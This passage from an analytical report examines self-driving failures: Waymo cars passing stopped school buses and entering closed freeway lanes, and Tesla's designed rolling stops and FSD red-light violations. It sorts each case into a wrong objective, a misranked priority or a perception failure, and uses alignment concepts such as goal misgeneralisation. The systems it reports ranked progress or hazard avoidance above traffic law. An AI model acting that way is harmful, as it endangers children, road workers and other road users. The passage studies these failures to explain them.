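| Before the August release | 0.05 | 4 | 0.5 | stays |
| After the August release | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | passes the bus |
| After a fix to the ranking only | 0.6 | 20 | 6 | stays |
| Old ranking, and the car really is holding someone up | 1 | 4 | 10 | passes the bus |
| New ranking, and the car really is holding someone up | 1 | 20 | 10 | stays |

The first two rows differ only in the software's estimate of the situation, so correcting that estimate prevents the violation. But the old ranking was wrong in both rows. With $L$ at 4, the car will always pass the bus if $b$ is large enough. Setting $L$ to 20 prevents this for every value of $b$.

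Waymo's explanation allows for the case in the fourth row. Waymo wrote that the car might judge that it was impeding the school bus "or another priority vehicle", such as a city bus waiting behind it. That judgement could have been true, and the car would then have passed the school bus with accurate beliefs about the road. In that case, the corrected-belief test would also point to a wrong objective. Waymo did not report how many of the 12 citations involved a second priority vehicle, but it attributed the whole problem to the new prediction method, so such true judgements were probably uncommon.

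It also helps to ask whether the car would have been right to go if its belief had been true. For Cruise's bus collision, the answer is yes, because if the hidden front of the bus really had been moving forward, there would have been no need to brake. For the school bus, it is no. Even if the driver was impatient to leave, other traffic would have to wait for the lights to go off and the arm to fold in. The false prediction therefore explains why the car went but doesn't excuse it, which makes the priority error the more important half of the diagnosis. (An ambulance stuck behind the car would be a harder case, and Waymo's word "appropriately" may leave room for one.)

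### One failure or two

One could argue that only one thing went wrong: an ordinary regression, in which an update to one part of a program breaks another part that worked before. The ranking of the two aims made no difference as long as the software rarely mistook a waiting car for an obstruction. An engineer who wrote the feature for clearing the way may have assumed that it would never be active while a bus was loading, and the August release broke that assumption.

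But a ranking that is safe only when every prediction is correct is faulty, because some predictions will always be wrong. So there were two faults, and each violation required both. The Cruise dragging was similar, in that a false belief about the woman's position combined with a rule that made it too easy to drive away. Here, though, the two faults can be dated separately from Waymo's account. The ranking was apparently in place before August 2025, and the bad predictions began with the new release.

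If Waymo had corrected only the predictions, it would have removed this cause of passing stopped buses, but the old ranking would have remained until another update or an odd-looking bus exposed it again. Changing the ranking protects against prediction errors that nobody has anticipated.

The August release also affects how much Waymo's safety record is worth as evidence. NHTSA noted that Waymo's ADS had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the release, and was adding about two million miles a week. Nearly all of those miles were therefore driven by software without the new predictions. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, they would undermine safety claims based on accumulated miles, because different software had driven those miles. The fault was also rare enough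 that a good deal of testing could miss it. In the roughly nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the fix, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles, or 1.5 million for each of the 12 citations. The number of violations was probably higher than 12, since the first known event led to no citation.

The car put one aim ahead of another that should have come first, but this is not goal misgeneralisation, because its designers had given it the aim it pursued. Waymo wanted its cars to get out of the way of buses and built a feature to make them do it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the designers never wanted the agent to run to the end of the level. If Waymo's designers also ranked the aims this way, or failed to rank them when they should have, the objective was misspecified.

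However, Waymo described the feature as designed but didn't say the same of the ranking. If a trained network decided between the two aims, the ranking could have come from training. Recorded traffic must contain very few situations in which a car faces a loading school bus and also seems to be blocking a priority vehicle. Even if training penalised passing the bus heavily enough, the network would have had few chances to learn which aim comes first, as in the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues about rare conflicts. That would be closer to goal misgeneralisation. Waymo has published no evidence of this, but the report doesn't rule it out.

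### Passings that the recall does not explain

Austin's school district has documented the problem best because it put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, lists 19 illegal passings between the start of the school year and 20 November. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one case, a car passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

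The five late violations prove less than the district supposed. Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November and didn't reach every car until the 17th, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. Old software can't explain violations after 17 November. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for almost a minute, according to a statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

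Some descriptions don't fit the mechanism in the recall, in which a car starts to yield and then drives on. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described cars that treated the bus like a stop sign and others that didn't stop at all. A car that never slows for the bus has either failed to recognise the bus and its signals or failed to apply the rule.

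Another possible explanation is that the cars treated the stop sign on a school bus like an ordinary one. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops, checks that the way is clear and goes, but traffic stopped for a school bus must stay until the sign folds away. Koopman made the same distinction and thought that systems trained end to end might well struggle with such rare rules. A car that perceived everything correctly but applied the ordinary rule would stop briefly and drive on, whether or not it seemed to be holding anyone up. Like the narrower rule about police officers, applying the wrong stop sign rule would count as a fault in the objective.

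Waymo's work after the recall suggests that it also suspected its cars were misperceiving the buses' signals. In early December, the company spent four hours in a district car park testing two cars with seven buses from different manufacturers. In February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that Waymo was collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns and conditions (The Verge, *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses*, 2026). Data on lighting patterns would help only if the cars had trouble telling when a bus's signals were on. According to Hafezizadeh, there were two or three more violations after the tests.

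The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On the day of the San Antonio flood, by contrast, Waymo responded by restricting where and when its cars drove. Such a restriction works whatever the cause of the fault, so by refusing one, Waymo made the outcome depend on its diagnosis being complete.

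### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation after the fix happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The NTSB describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may still revise. A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car heading east, in the left of the two through-lanes, was the first vehicle to stop.

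Three cars then passed the bus from behind, in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

This was almost certainly a capability failure. The car had stopped for the bus without help, and a "Yes" would presumably have kept it there, since there would otherwise have been little point in asking. The mechanism in the recall seems not to have been involved. The car was not in the bus's way, because there were two lanes between them, and the wrong answer is enough to explain why the car left.

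The false belief came from a person, though, and the software acted on it while the evidence against it was in plain view of the car. How far the software should trust such an answer depends on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that it put the chance of active signals at 90 percent and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

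$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

The chance of driving past a bus while children board is then still nearly one in six, down from 90 percent. Waiting would be the better choice if passing an active bus is more than about 5.4 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, which it surely is. Treating the assistant's answer as final, and so discarding what the car's own cameras show, would be an error in forming beliefs, whereas driving on despite a recognized one-in-six risk would be a questionable priority. The NTSB has not reported how the software used the answer or why the assistant got it wrong.

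The question may have contributed to the error because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" is the right answer if either is false. An assistant who could see the bus but not its lights might have answered differently if the software had presented two separate questions. Four human drivers had also passed the bus by the time the answer came, which could have made the bus seem inactive.

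Almost six weeks before this incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. The wording raises the possibility that an assistant might give a car permission to pass, and so take over its ranking of aims, rather than supply a fact and leave the ranking to the car, as in Austin. NHTSA also requested video of each violation, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Those recordings would show directly whether a car had expected the bus to move. A Senate investigation later raised concerns about remote assistance, as School Bus Fleet reported.

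The Austin incident also bears on a rival theory, suggested by The Verge, that Waymo's cars might be picking up dangerous human habits as the company made them more assertive. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspected that Waymo was moving towards end-to-end learning from human driving, and thought the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Human drivers in Austin do provide bad examples to learn from, since the city's cameras still record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year.

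Two incidents count against the theory that Waymo cars learned to do as the surrounding traffic does instead of obeying the law. On 12 January, the Waymo car stopped first and stayed while four human drivers went past. In the incident with the student in the road, the other vehicles had stopped at the intersection and the Waymo car drove through. A car that copied the traffic around it would have done the opposite both times. It is harder to rule out that the cars learned habits from human drivers in general. If the cars had learned to copy surrounding traffic, that would be goal misgeneralisation provided that the training signal punished illegal passing. If the signal simply rewarded resemblance to human drivers, the objective would be misspecified.

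### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix had worked, and closed PE25013 in favour of it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as writing that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. NHTSA intends to find out what caused them. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

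"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total. About two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix, and almost a year between the fix and the query, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate dropped sharply. Austin's figures allow a rough check for the first few weeks after the fix. The district counted 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then five more by mid-January, which is about 0.6 a week, or about 1 a week excluding some three weeks of school holidays. That would be a modest improvement, but five incidents are too few to be sure of it.

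Several causes could produce violations after a change in the ranking, and they would leave different traces:

| Cause | When a car would pass a bus | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The fix missed some cases of the old ranking | when the software judges that the car is holding up a priority vehicle | priority error, usually set off by a false belief |
| The software misreads the bus's signals | more often with unusual lights or awkward angles, and sometimes without stopping | capability failure |
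| The software treats the stop arm as an ordinary stop sign | after a short stop, whether or not anyone seems held up | fault in the objective |
| An assistant gives a wrong answer | only after the car has sent a question | capability failure |

The 12 January incident belongs in the last row, and the cars that reportedly never stopped belong in the second, unless they lacked the rule. If NHTSA finds that most of the later incidents were of these kinds, some of the violations before the fix may have had the same causes, and the priority error that Waymo reported would explain a smaller share of the violations. It would still be a real fault, because Waymo's engineers identified it and changed it.

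The NTSB's investigation may give a fuller answer. It covers the 12 January incident and similar ones in Austin, including a violation two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agency is also investigating another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

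In its reply to the recall query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, something it changed after the recall probably worked, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car can also pass a stopped bus without getting a citation. In Austin, bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The district found them only when the news from Atlanta prompted it to review its camera footage, according to its assistant police chief in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In Atlanta, where reports depend on someone noticing the car at the time, a lack of citations is much weaker evidence of improvement.

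## Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026

In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic. Waymo had identified one aim overriding another in the school bus recall, but here it blamed a wrong priority, a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both, and didn't specify which cars had which fault. It changed the software to address both faults, but its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times in the autumn, and California banned them from its freeways.

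Waymo only began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, pointed out around the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both later caused problems for Waymo.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

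Recall 26E035 covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's amended report of 2 July 2026 describes two groups of events behind it. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs and mentioned no competing aim. With correct information about the closure, a car would presumably have taken another route, so these were capability failures under the corrected-belief test. Because the closures were planned, Waymo could also have given the cars that information beforehand.

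Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to the cars wrongly putting the need to avoid "other freeway hazards" first "and/or" not recognising the construction zone.

The cars drove between the cones, which suggests that the software had detected them as objects to avoid. But the software can detect every cone in a row without recognising that the row closes a lane.

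Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards", which might have included slow vehicles or traffic braking to merge. A closed lane would look like a good escape from either, because it is usually emptier than the lanes beside it. If this was the cause, the cars were avoiding one danger by moving towards another, rather than putting progress ahead of safety. That can be the right choice, as a human driver might swerve through cones to avoid a serious crash. The fault would then lie in how the software weighed the two dangers.

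### Why "and/or" matters

The phrase links a priority error to a capability failure, and it covers cars that would need different repairs. In an invented example, staying in lane near a hazard carries an expected penalty of 3. The software should estimate the chance that the next lane is closed at 0.9 and the penalty for entering a closed lane at 10. It multiplies its own estimates of these two figures, and the car moves over if the product is below 3. Every car in the table wrongly moves over.

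| Believed chance of closure | Penalty for entering | Expected penalty | With the belief corrected | With the penalty corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | stays (9) | enters (2) |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | enters (2.7) | stays (9) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | stays (4.5) | stays (5) |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | enters (2.7) | enters (2) |

The first car only fails to recognise the closure, and the second only gives it too little weight. The cars in the last two rows have both faults. In the third row the faults are mild, and fixing either one is enough to keep the car out of closed lanes. In the last row they are severe, and the car keeps entering closed lanes until engineers fix both. Under the corrected-belief test, the mild case would count as a capability failure and the severe one as a wrong objective, even though both cars have both faults.

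The seven Bay Area cars may not all have had the same fault, because they may have encountered different hazards. Waymo's engineers could tell the faults apart by checking whether each car's software had marked the lane as closed before the car moved into it.

Some details suggest that failure to recognise construction zones was at least part of the problem. Waymo described the defect as entering a construction zone and driving "at speed" in it. A car that had knowingly driven through a row of cones to avoid a hazard would have had reason to slow down afterwards. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, whose Waymo car drove through a construction zone in May. He remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". Software that hadn't recognised the zone might speed up in an empty lane. However,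 Waymo's remedy included slowing the car when it might be in a construction zone, which suggests that the old software did not reliably do so, and that a car could have recognised the zone and still kept up its speed.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opens by attributing the recall to repeated failures to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. That fits Phoenix but is only half of Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area.

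After the Bay Area events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify and address the root causes. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, so it presumably thought it had done this. Yet the amended report, a week later, still contained "and/or", and Waymo had left the section on the cause blank. Waymo may have known which cars had which fault and not published it, or it may have decided that the distinction didn't matter because it had a remedy for both.

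As in the school bus recall, Waymo did not say whether engineers set the ranking or a trained network learned it. A network could have learned that moving into an empty lane is a good way to avoid a hazard, which is usually true.

### A remedy for both faults

In a version of the report submitted on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy as software improvements to avoid construction zones and to detect when a car was inside one. The amended report lists three changes to the software:

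- better recognition of freeway construction zones;
- more appropriate priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards;
- lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

Both versions describe the defect, including the wrong priority, in the same words. The later mention of a change in priority therefore probably describes the remedy more fully and is not a new diagnosis.

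The repair test gives a mixed result because Waymo changed both the information the cars have and their priorities. Waymo also listed a wrong priority as part of the defect, which strengthens the case for a priority error. But this remains only a possible cause, because Waymo did not tie it to a particular car.

Slowing down when the car "may be" in a construction zone is a different kind of repair because it improves how the car acts when its software is uncertain. Cruise's software handled uncertainty badly when it relied on one uncertain label after hitting a pedestrian. Slowing down gives the car more time to detect workers and makes it less likely to kill one if it makes a mistake.

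Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and to use remote assistance more if a car entered one. These changes could help whatever the cause, so they aren't evidence for either diagnosis.

### Eleven more entries

All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. According to AutoSpies' summary of the filing for a second recall, 26E086, eight further incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) adds that the three cars on 9 November drove through coned-off roadworks three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures.

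The number of entries barely fell, from 13 in 38 days (11 April to 18 May) to 11 in 40 days (1 October to 9 November). The rate per mile may have fallen further, since Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the company expanded its Californian service area in August, which may have added freeway trips. But the entries came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so the 24 entries may represent only a handful of separate failures, which is too few to measure how much the remedy helped.

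The gap between the two periods may be more informative. The autumn count begins more than three months after Waymo resumed freeway driving. If no car entered a closed lane during those months, the remedy may have worked until a later software release partly undid it or the cars encountered an unfamiliar arrangement of cones. If cars also entered closed lanes in the summer, the remedy was probably incomplete from the start.

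On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones (quoted in Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The statement does not give the cause of the incursions. The condition for lifting the ban is similarly broad, requiring evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states.

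Sources give different dates for the November incidents. Kelety reports that, according to the DMV, three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 on 5 November, whereas the accounts of Waymo's filing date three entries to 9 November. These may be separate incidents, with the first three cars included in the earlier count of eight. If they are the same incident, one date is wrong. Waymo had not yet changed its operating limits by 5 November, so only the later date would show that the change failed.

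On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, including some with its sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover. The Straits Times reported Waymo's explanation that a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. In that explanation, Waymo did not specify whether the car fails to recognise the closure or recognises it but gives something else priority. Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways while it developed the final remedy.

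The recurrence doesn't favour either half of the June explanation, because the June remedy addressed both. The software may still have failed to recognise some closures or given them too little weight. The inclusion of sixth-generation vehicles is a slight reason to doubt that one generation's sensors caused the problem, although Waymo may have included them only as a precaution.

### The car that tried to pass the highway patrol

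On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that someone could clear debris ahead. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop all the traffic behind them. A driverless Waymo car tried to get past. The highway patrol confirmed that several officers used their vehicles to block it and that it then stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

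Descriptions of the passenger video of the attempt differ. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes the car edging towards a gap and hesitating before an officer closed it. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes the car trying to speed past two weaving patrol cars in the left lane. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) mentions that the car had its turn signal on at one point. Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, notes that one reposted copy is labelled as sped up, so editing may explain some of the apparent haste.

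The car's software may not have recognised the manoeuvre. Patrol cars moving slowly in front of an open road look much like other slow vehicles, which drivers normally overtake after signalling. To stay back, the software had to infer that the patrol cars were working together to block every lane.

Alternatively, the car may have recognised the manoeuvre correctly but prioritised progress. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* repeats earlier reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively. But an aggressive car that mistook the patrol cars for slow traffic would also try to pass them, so trying to pass doesn't show that the car had the wrong priority.

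The June recall also suggests that, if the software treated the weaving patrol cars as hazards, the car may have been moving away from them rather than saving time. This would be the same kind of priority error Waymo described for the Bay Area, provided the software also recognized that the officers were holding traffic back.

Misunderstanding seems the most likely explanation, because traffic breaks are uncommon and the reported use of a turn signal fits an ordinary attempt to overtake. The car's eventual compliance is weak evidence either way, because officers had physically blocked it. Knowing whether another gap opened later and the car still stayed back would be more informative.

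Waymo could test these explanations by rerunning the encounter in simulation and giving the software the correct information that the patrol cars are holding all the traffic. If the car then stays back, it had misread the manoeuvre. If it still tries to pass, its priorities were wrong, and another run without the penalty for delay would show which priority was responsible. The car would stop trying to pass if it had been passing to save time, but not if it had been passing to escape a hazard.

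The June update may not have helped here. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break to clear debris might not look like one. Jalopnik mentions a construction vehicle and workers ahead, so the improved response may have depended on whether the software had detected them.

Waymo had not replied to NBC Bay Area's questions when the station reported the incident. Two weeks later, the company gave a much more useful account of a different encounter, reported in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. An officer had tied police tape between a pole and a patrol vehicle near a stopped Waymo car. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which inched forward until the officer signalled it to stop. That account identifies the change in the car's surroundings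 that prompted it to move. An equivalent account of the Interstate 280 incident would explain how the software interpreted what the patrol cars were doing when the car started to go around them.

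## Tesla's rolling stops and red-light violations, 2022 to 2026

Waymo treated its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes as mistakes, but Tesla deliberately designed some of its cars to roll through stop signs. It withdrew the function only after meeting with NHTSA about it. Later versions of Tesla's software learned to drive largely from people, many of whom also roll through stop signs. NHTSA has since opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove the wrong way while using Tesla's software. The rolling stops were clearly competent behaviour in pursuit of an objective Tesla had chosen, but the red-light violations have at least three possible explanations.

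### Seven conditions for not stopping

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary streets while a human driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla gave a limited group of drivers a software release for the test version, FSD Beta, with a new function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign, without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

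- the function was switched on in the FSD Beta profile settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- the car had sufficient visibility on its approach;
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

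If any condition was not met, the car would come to a complete stop. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. Tesla met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on the recall on 20 January, and planned to start disabling the function with a software update in early February.

The corrected-belief test gives an unusually clear result here, because a car that perceived an empty intersection perfectly would still have rolled through it. Better perception might even have made the car roll through more often, since it would have met the visibility condition at more intersections.

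The repair test gives the same result, because Tesla switched the function off and did not change what the car could recognise. None of the Cruise or Waymo recalls gave such a clear result on both tests. Tesla was also more open about the cause than Waymo or Cruise, and wrote that it had designed the function to behave this way.

### Whose objective counts

It is less clear that this was a misspecified objective, because Tesla specified the behavior it intended. If "ideal" means what Tesla's designers had in mind, then the ideal, design and revealed objectives in Shah and colleagues' scheme all matched. On that reading, nothing failed, because the car did what its designers intended in the conditions they intended.

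If "ideal" means what the law requires, the design objective was wrong from the start. The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* notes that most states require a full stop, although no federal rule does. Tesla's filing accordingly describes the danger as a higher risk of collision and doesn't mention lawbreaking. Drivers also had some control, since the rolling-stop function worked only with the right setting. The car's maker, its driver and the authorities could therefore each have wanted something different at the same stop sign, and a recording of the car's beliefs couldn't settle whose wishes should count.

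There is a reasonable case for Tesla's choice. A driver who rolls through an empty intersection at walking pace saves a little time and probably endangers nobody. Many people drive like this, so a car that always stops fully may annoy or surprise the driver behind.

But the conditions were based on what the software detected, which may differ from what was there. The Drive similarly noted that the function assumed the car would correctly identify the type of intersection, the speed limits and everyone nearby. A full stop gives the software and the driver time to correct a mistake. In two seconds, a car on the crossing road at 30 mph covers about 27 metres, which may be enough to bring it out from behind a parked van. A rule to always stop also applies however confident the software is that the road is clear, much as Waymo's new ranking for school buses applies even when a prediction is wrong.

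The lack of known crashes doesn't settle the argument. The rolling-stop function existed for about 15 months and worked only at very low speeds in quiet places with a driver supervising, so we would expect few crashes even if it made them somewhat more likely.

### Learning to stop from people who don't

Tesla could disable the rolling stop easily because it was a separate function with a switch. That changed with version 12 of FSD, released to customers in early 2024. Tesla described this version as a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced its hand-written code for city streets.

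The simplest way to train such a network is imitation. Let $s$ be what the cameras recorded at some moment, $a$ what the human driver did next, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that the network gives to that action. Training adjusts the network to make this sum over all the recordings as small as possible:

$$\sum -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The sum shrinks as the network gives higher probabilities to what the recorded drivers did. It reflects stop signs, safety and the law only to the extent that those drivers took account of them.

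In a hypothetical set of training recordings, 60 percent of drivers roll through a quiet all-way stop at 5 mph and 40 percent stop. A network that learns these proportions exactly and picks actions at random according to them will roll through 60 percent of the time. If it always picks the most common action, it will roll through every time, breaking the law more often than the drivers it learned from. A network trained instead to predict the average speed would pass through at 3 mph, which none of the drivers did.

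"Objective" can therefore mean several things for a system trained to imitate drivers. The design objective is to resemble the recorded drivers. Those drivers had their own objectives, such as getting home without an accident or a fine. The company probably wants something like good, lawful driving and uses the recordings as a stand-in for it. If Tesla rewarded the car for resembling ordinary drivers and it then rolled through stop signs, it would be faithfully following a misspecified objective.

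A developer that trains a network on human driving can still discourage rolling stops by keeping only clips of full stops, penalising violations in simulation or adding a separate check on the network's output. After the 2022 recall, Tesla had an obvious reason to do some of this. If its training consistently favoured full stops and the network still rolled through signs that it recognised, the diagnosis would be closer to goal misgeneralisation. The diagnosis therefore depends on which clips Tesla kept and how it scored them, even when the behaviour on the road is the same.

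The repair test also becomes much less informative. Retraining on new clips can improve a network's recognition and change its preferences at the same time, and a release note that mentions better handling of stop signs doesn't distinguish between the two. The next major version may make them harder to separate, since Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes a much bigger network with "tighter coupling between prediction and control".

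Speeding is another common human violation that a driving system might copy. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, opened for review on 9 October 2026, alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence so far is four reported incidents, including three social media videos, with no crashes. Lambert (2026) noted in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that videos from the robotaxis' launch in Austin in June 2025 also showed cars speeding.

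Copying is only one possible explanation. The cars might fail to recognise that a school zone is active, or Tesla might deliberately allow some speeding. The Swedish article *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from Dagens PS, mentions Tesla's promise that its cars would not exceed the limit by more than 10 percent. Such a margin would resemble the rolling stop, because Tesla would be choosing how far a car may depart from the posted rule.

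Not every missed stop sign suggests a copied habit. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the system could have been either FSD or Autopilot, which is older and simpler. The car may just have missed the sign.

### The investigation into red lights and wrong-way driving

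On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25012), the first stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, 14 of which involved a crash or fire. Ten incidents caused a total of 23 injuries, none fatal.

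NHTSA drew on complaints from owners, crash reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order, and media reports. Some reports allege several kinds of violation, so the rows in this table overlap:

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Manufacturer crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandling a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
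| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six red-light crash reports, the car entered the intersection against the light and then collided with other vehicles. Four of these collisions caused injuries. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seemed to stop completely and then set off while the light was still red. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

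The number of complaints had grown to 62 by 3 December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These counts can't be turned into a failure rate, because not every equipped car uses FSD and many drivers who intervene in time never complain. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA thought that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

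PE25012 is easily confused with the visibility investigation, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis, the next stage, in March 2026. PE25012 had apparently led to neither an upgrade nor a recall by late October 2026. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists only its opening, and La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still included red lights and wrong lanes among the open questions about Tesla's software.

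### The driver as part of the system

FSD requires a fully attentive driver, who remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. NHTSA's investigation therefore focuses on whether sudden actions by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision". Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

A car that sets off while the light is red gives its driver little time to react. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it travels 5 metres in about 2.2 seconds, which is far enough to enter the path of cross traffic at many intersections. In that time the driver has to notice that the car is moving, check that the light is still red and brake. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect it to set off again on red. A rolling stop was different because the driver had to switch the function on and the car was already moving slowly.

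Supervision also affects the evidence, because a crash means that both the software and the driver failed to prevent it, while a near miss may leave no public record. The driver may also have made the car move by pressing the accelerator, which is one reason NHTSA asked Tesla for records of pedal and steering inputs.

### Three explanations for running a red light

**The software missed the light or assigned it to the wrong lane.** From a large intersection, a car's cameras may see one signal for left turns, another for traffic going straight and a third at the next junction. If the software assigns a green turn arrow to a lane that has a red light, the car will drive into cross traffic. This would be a capability failure, because the car would have waited if it had identified the correct signal. Some owners alleged that the car's screen showed the wrong signal. The cluster in Joppa also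 fits this explanation, since an awkwardly placed signal or a map error would mislead many cars at the same spot.

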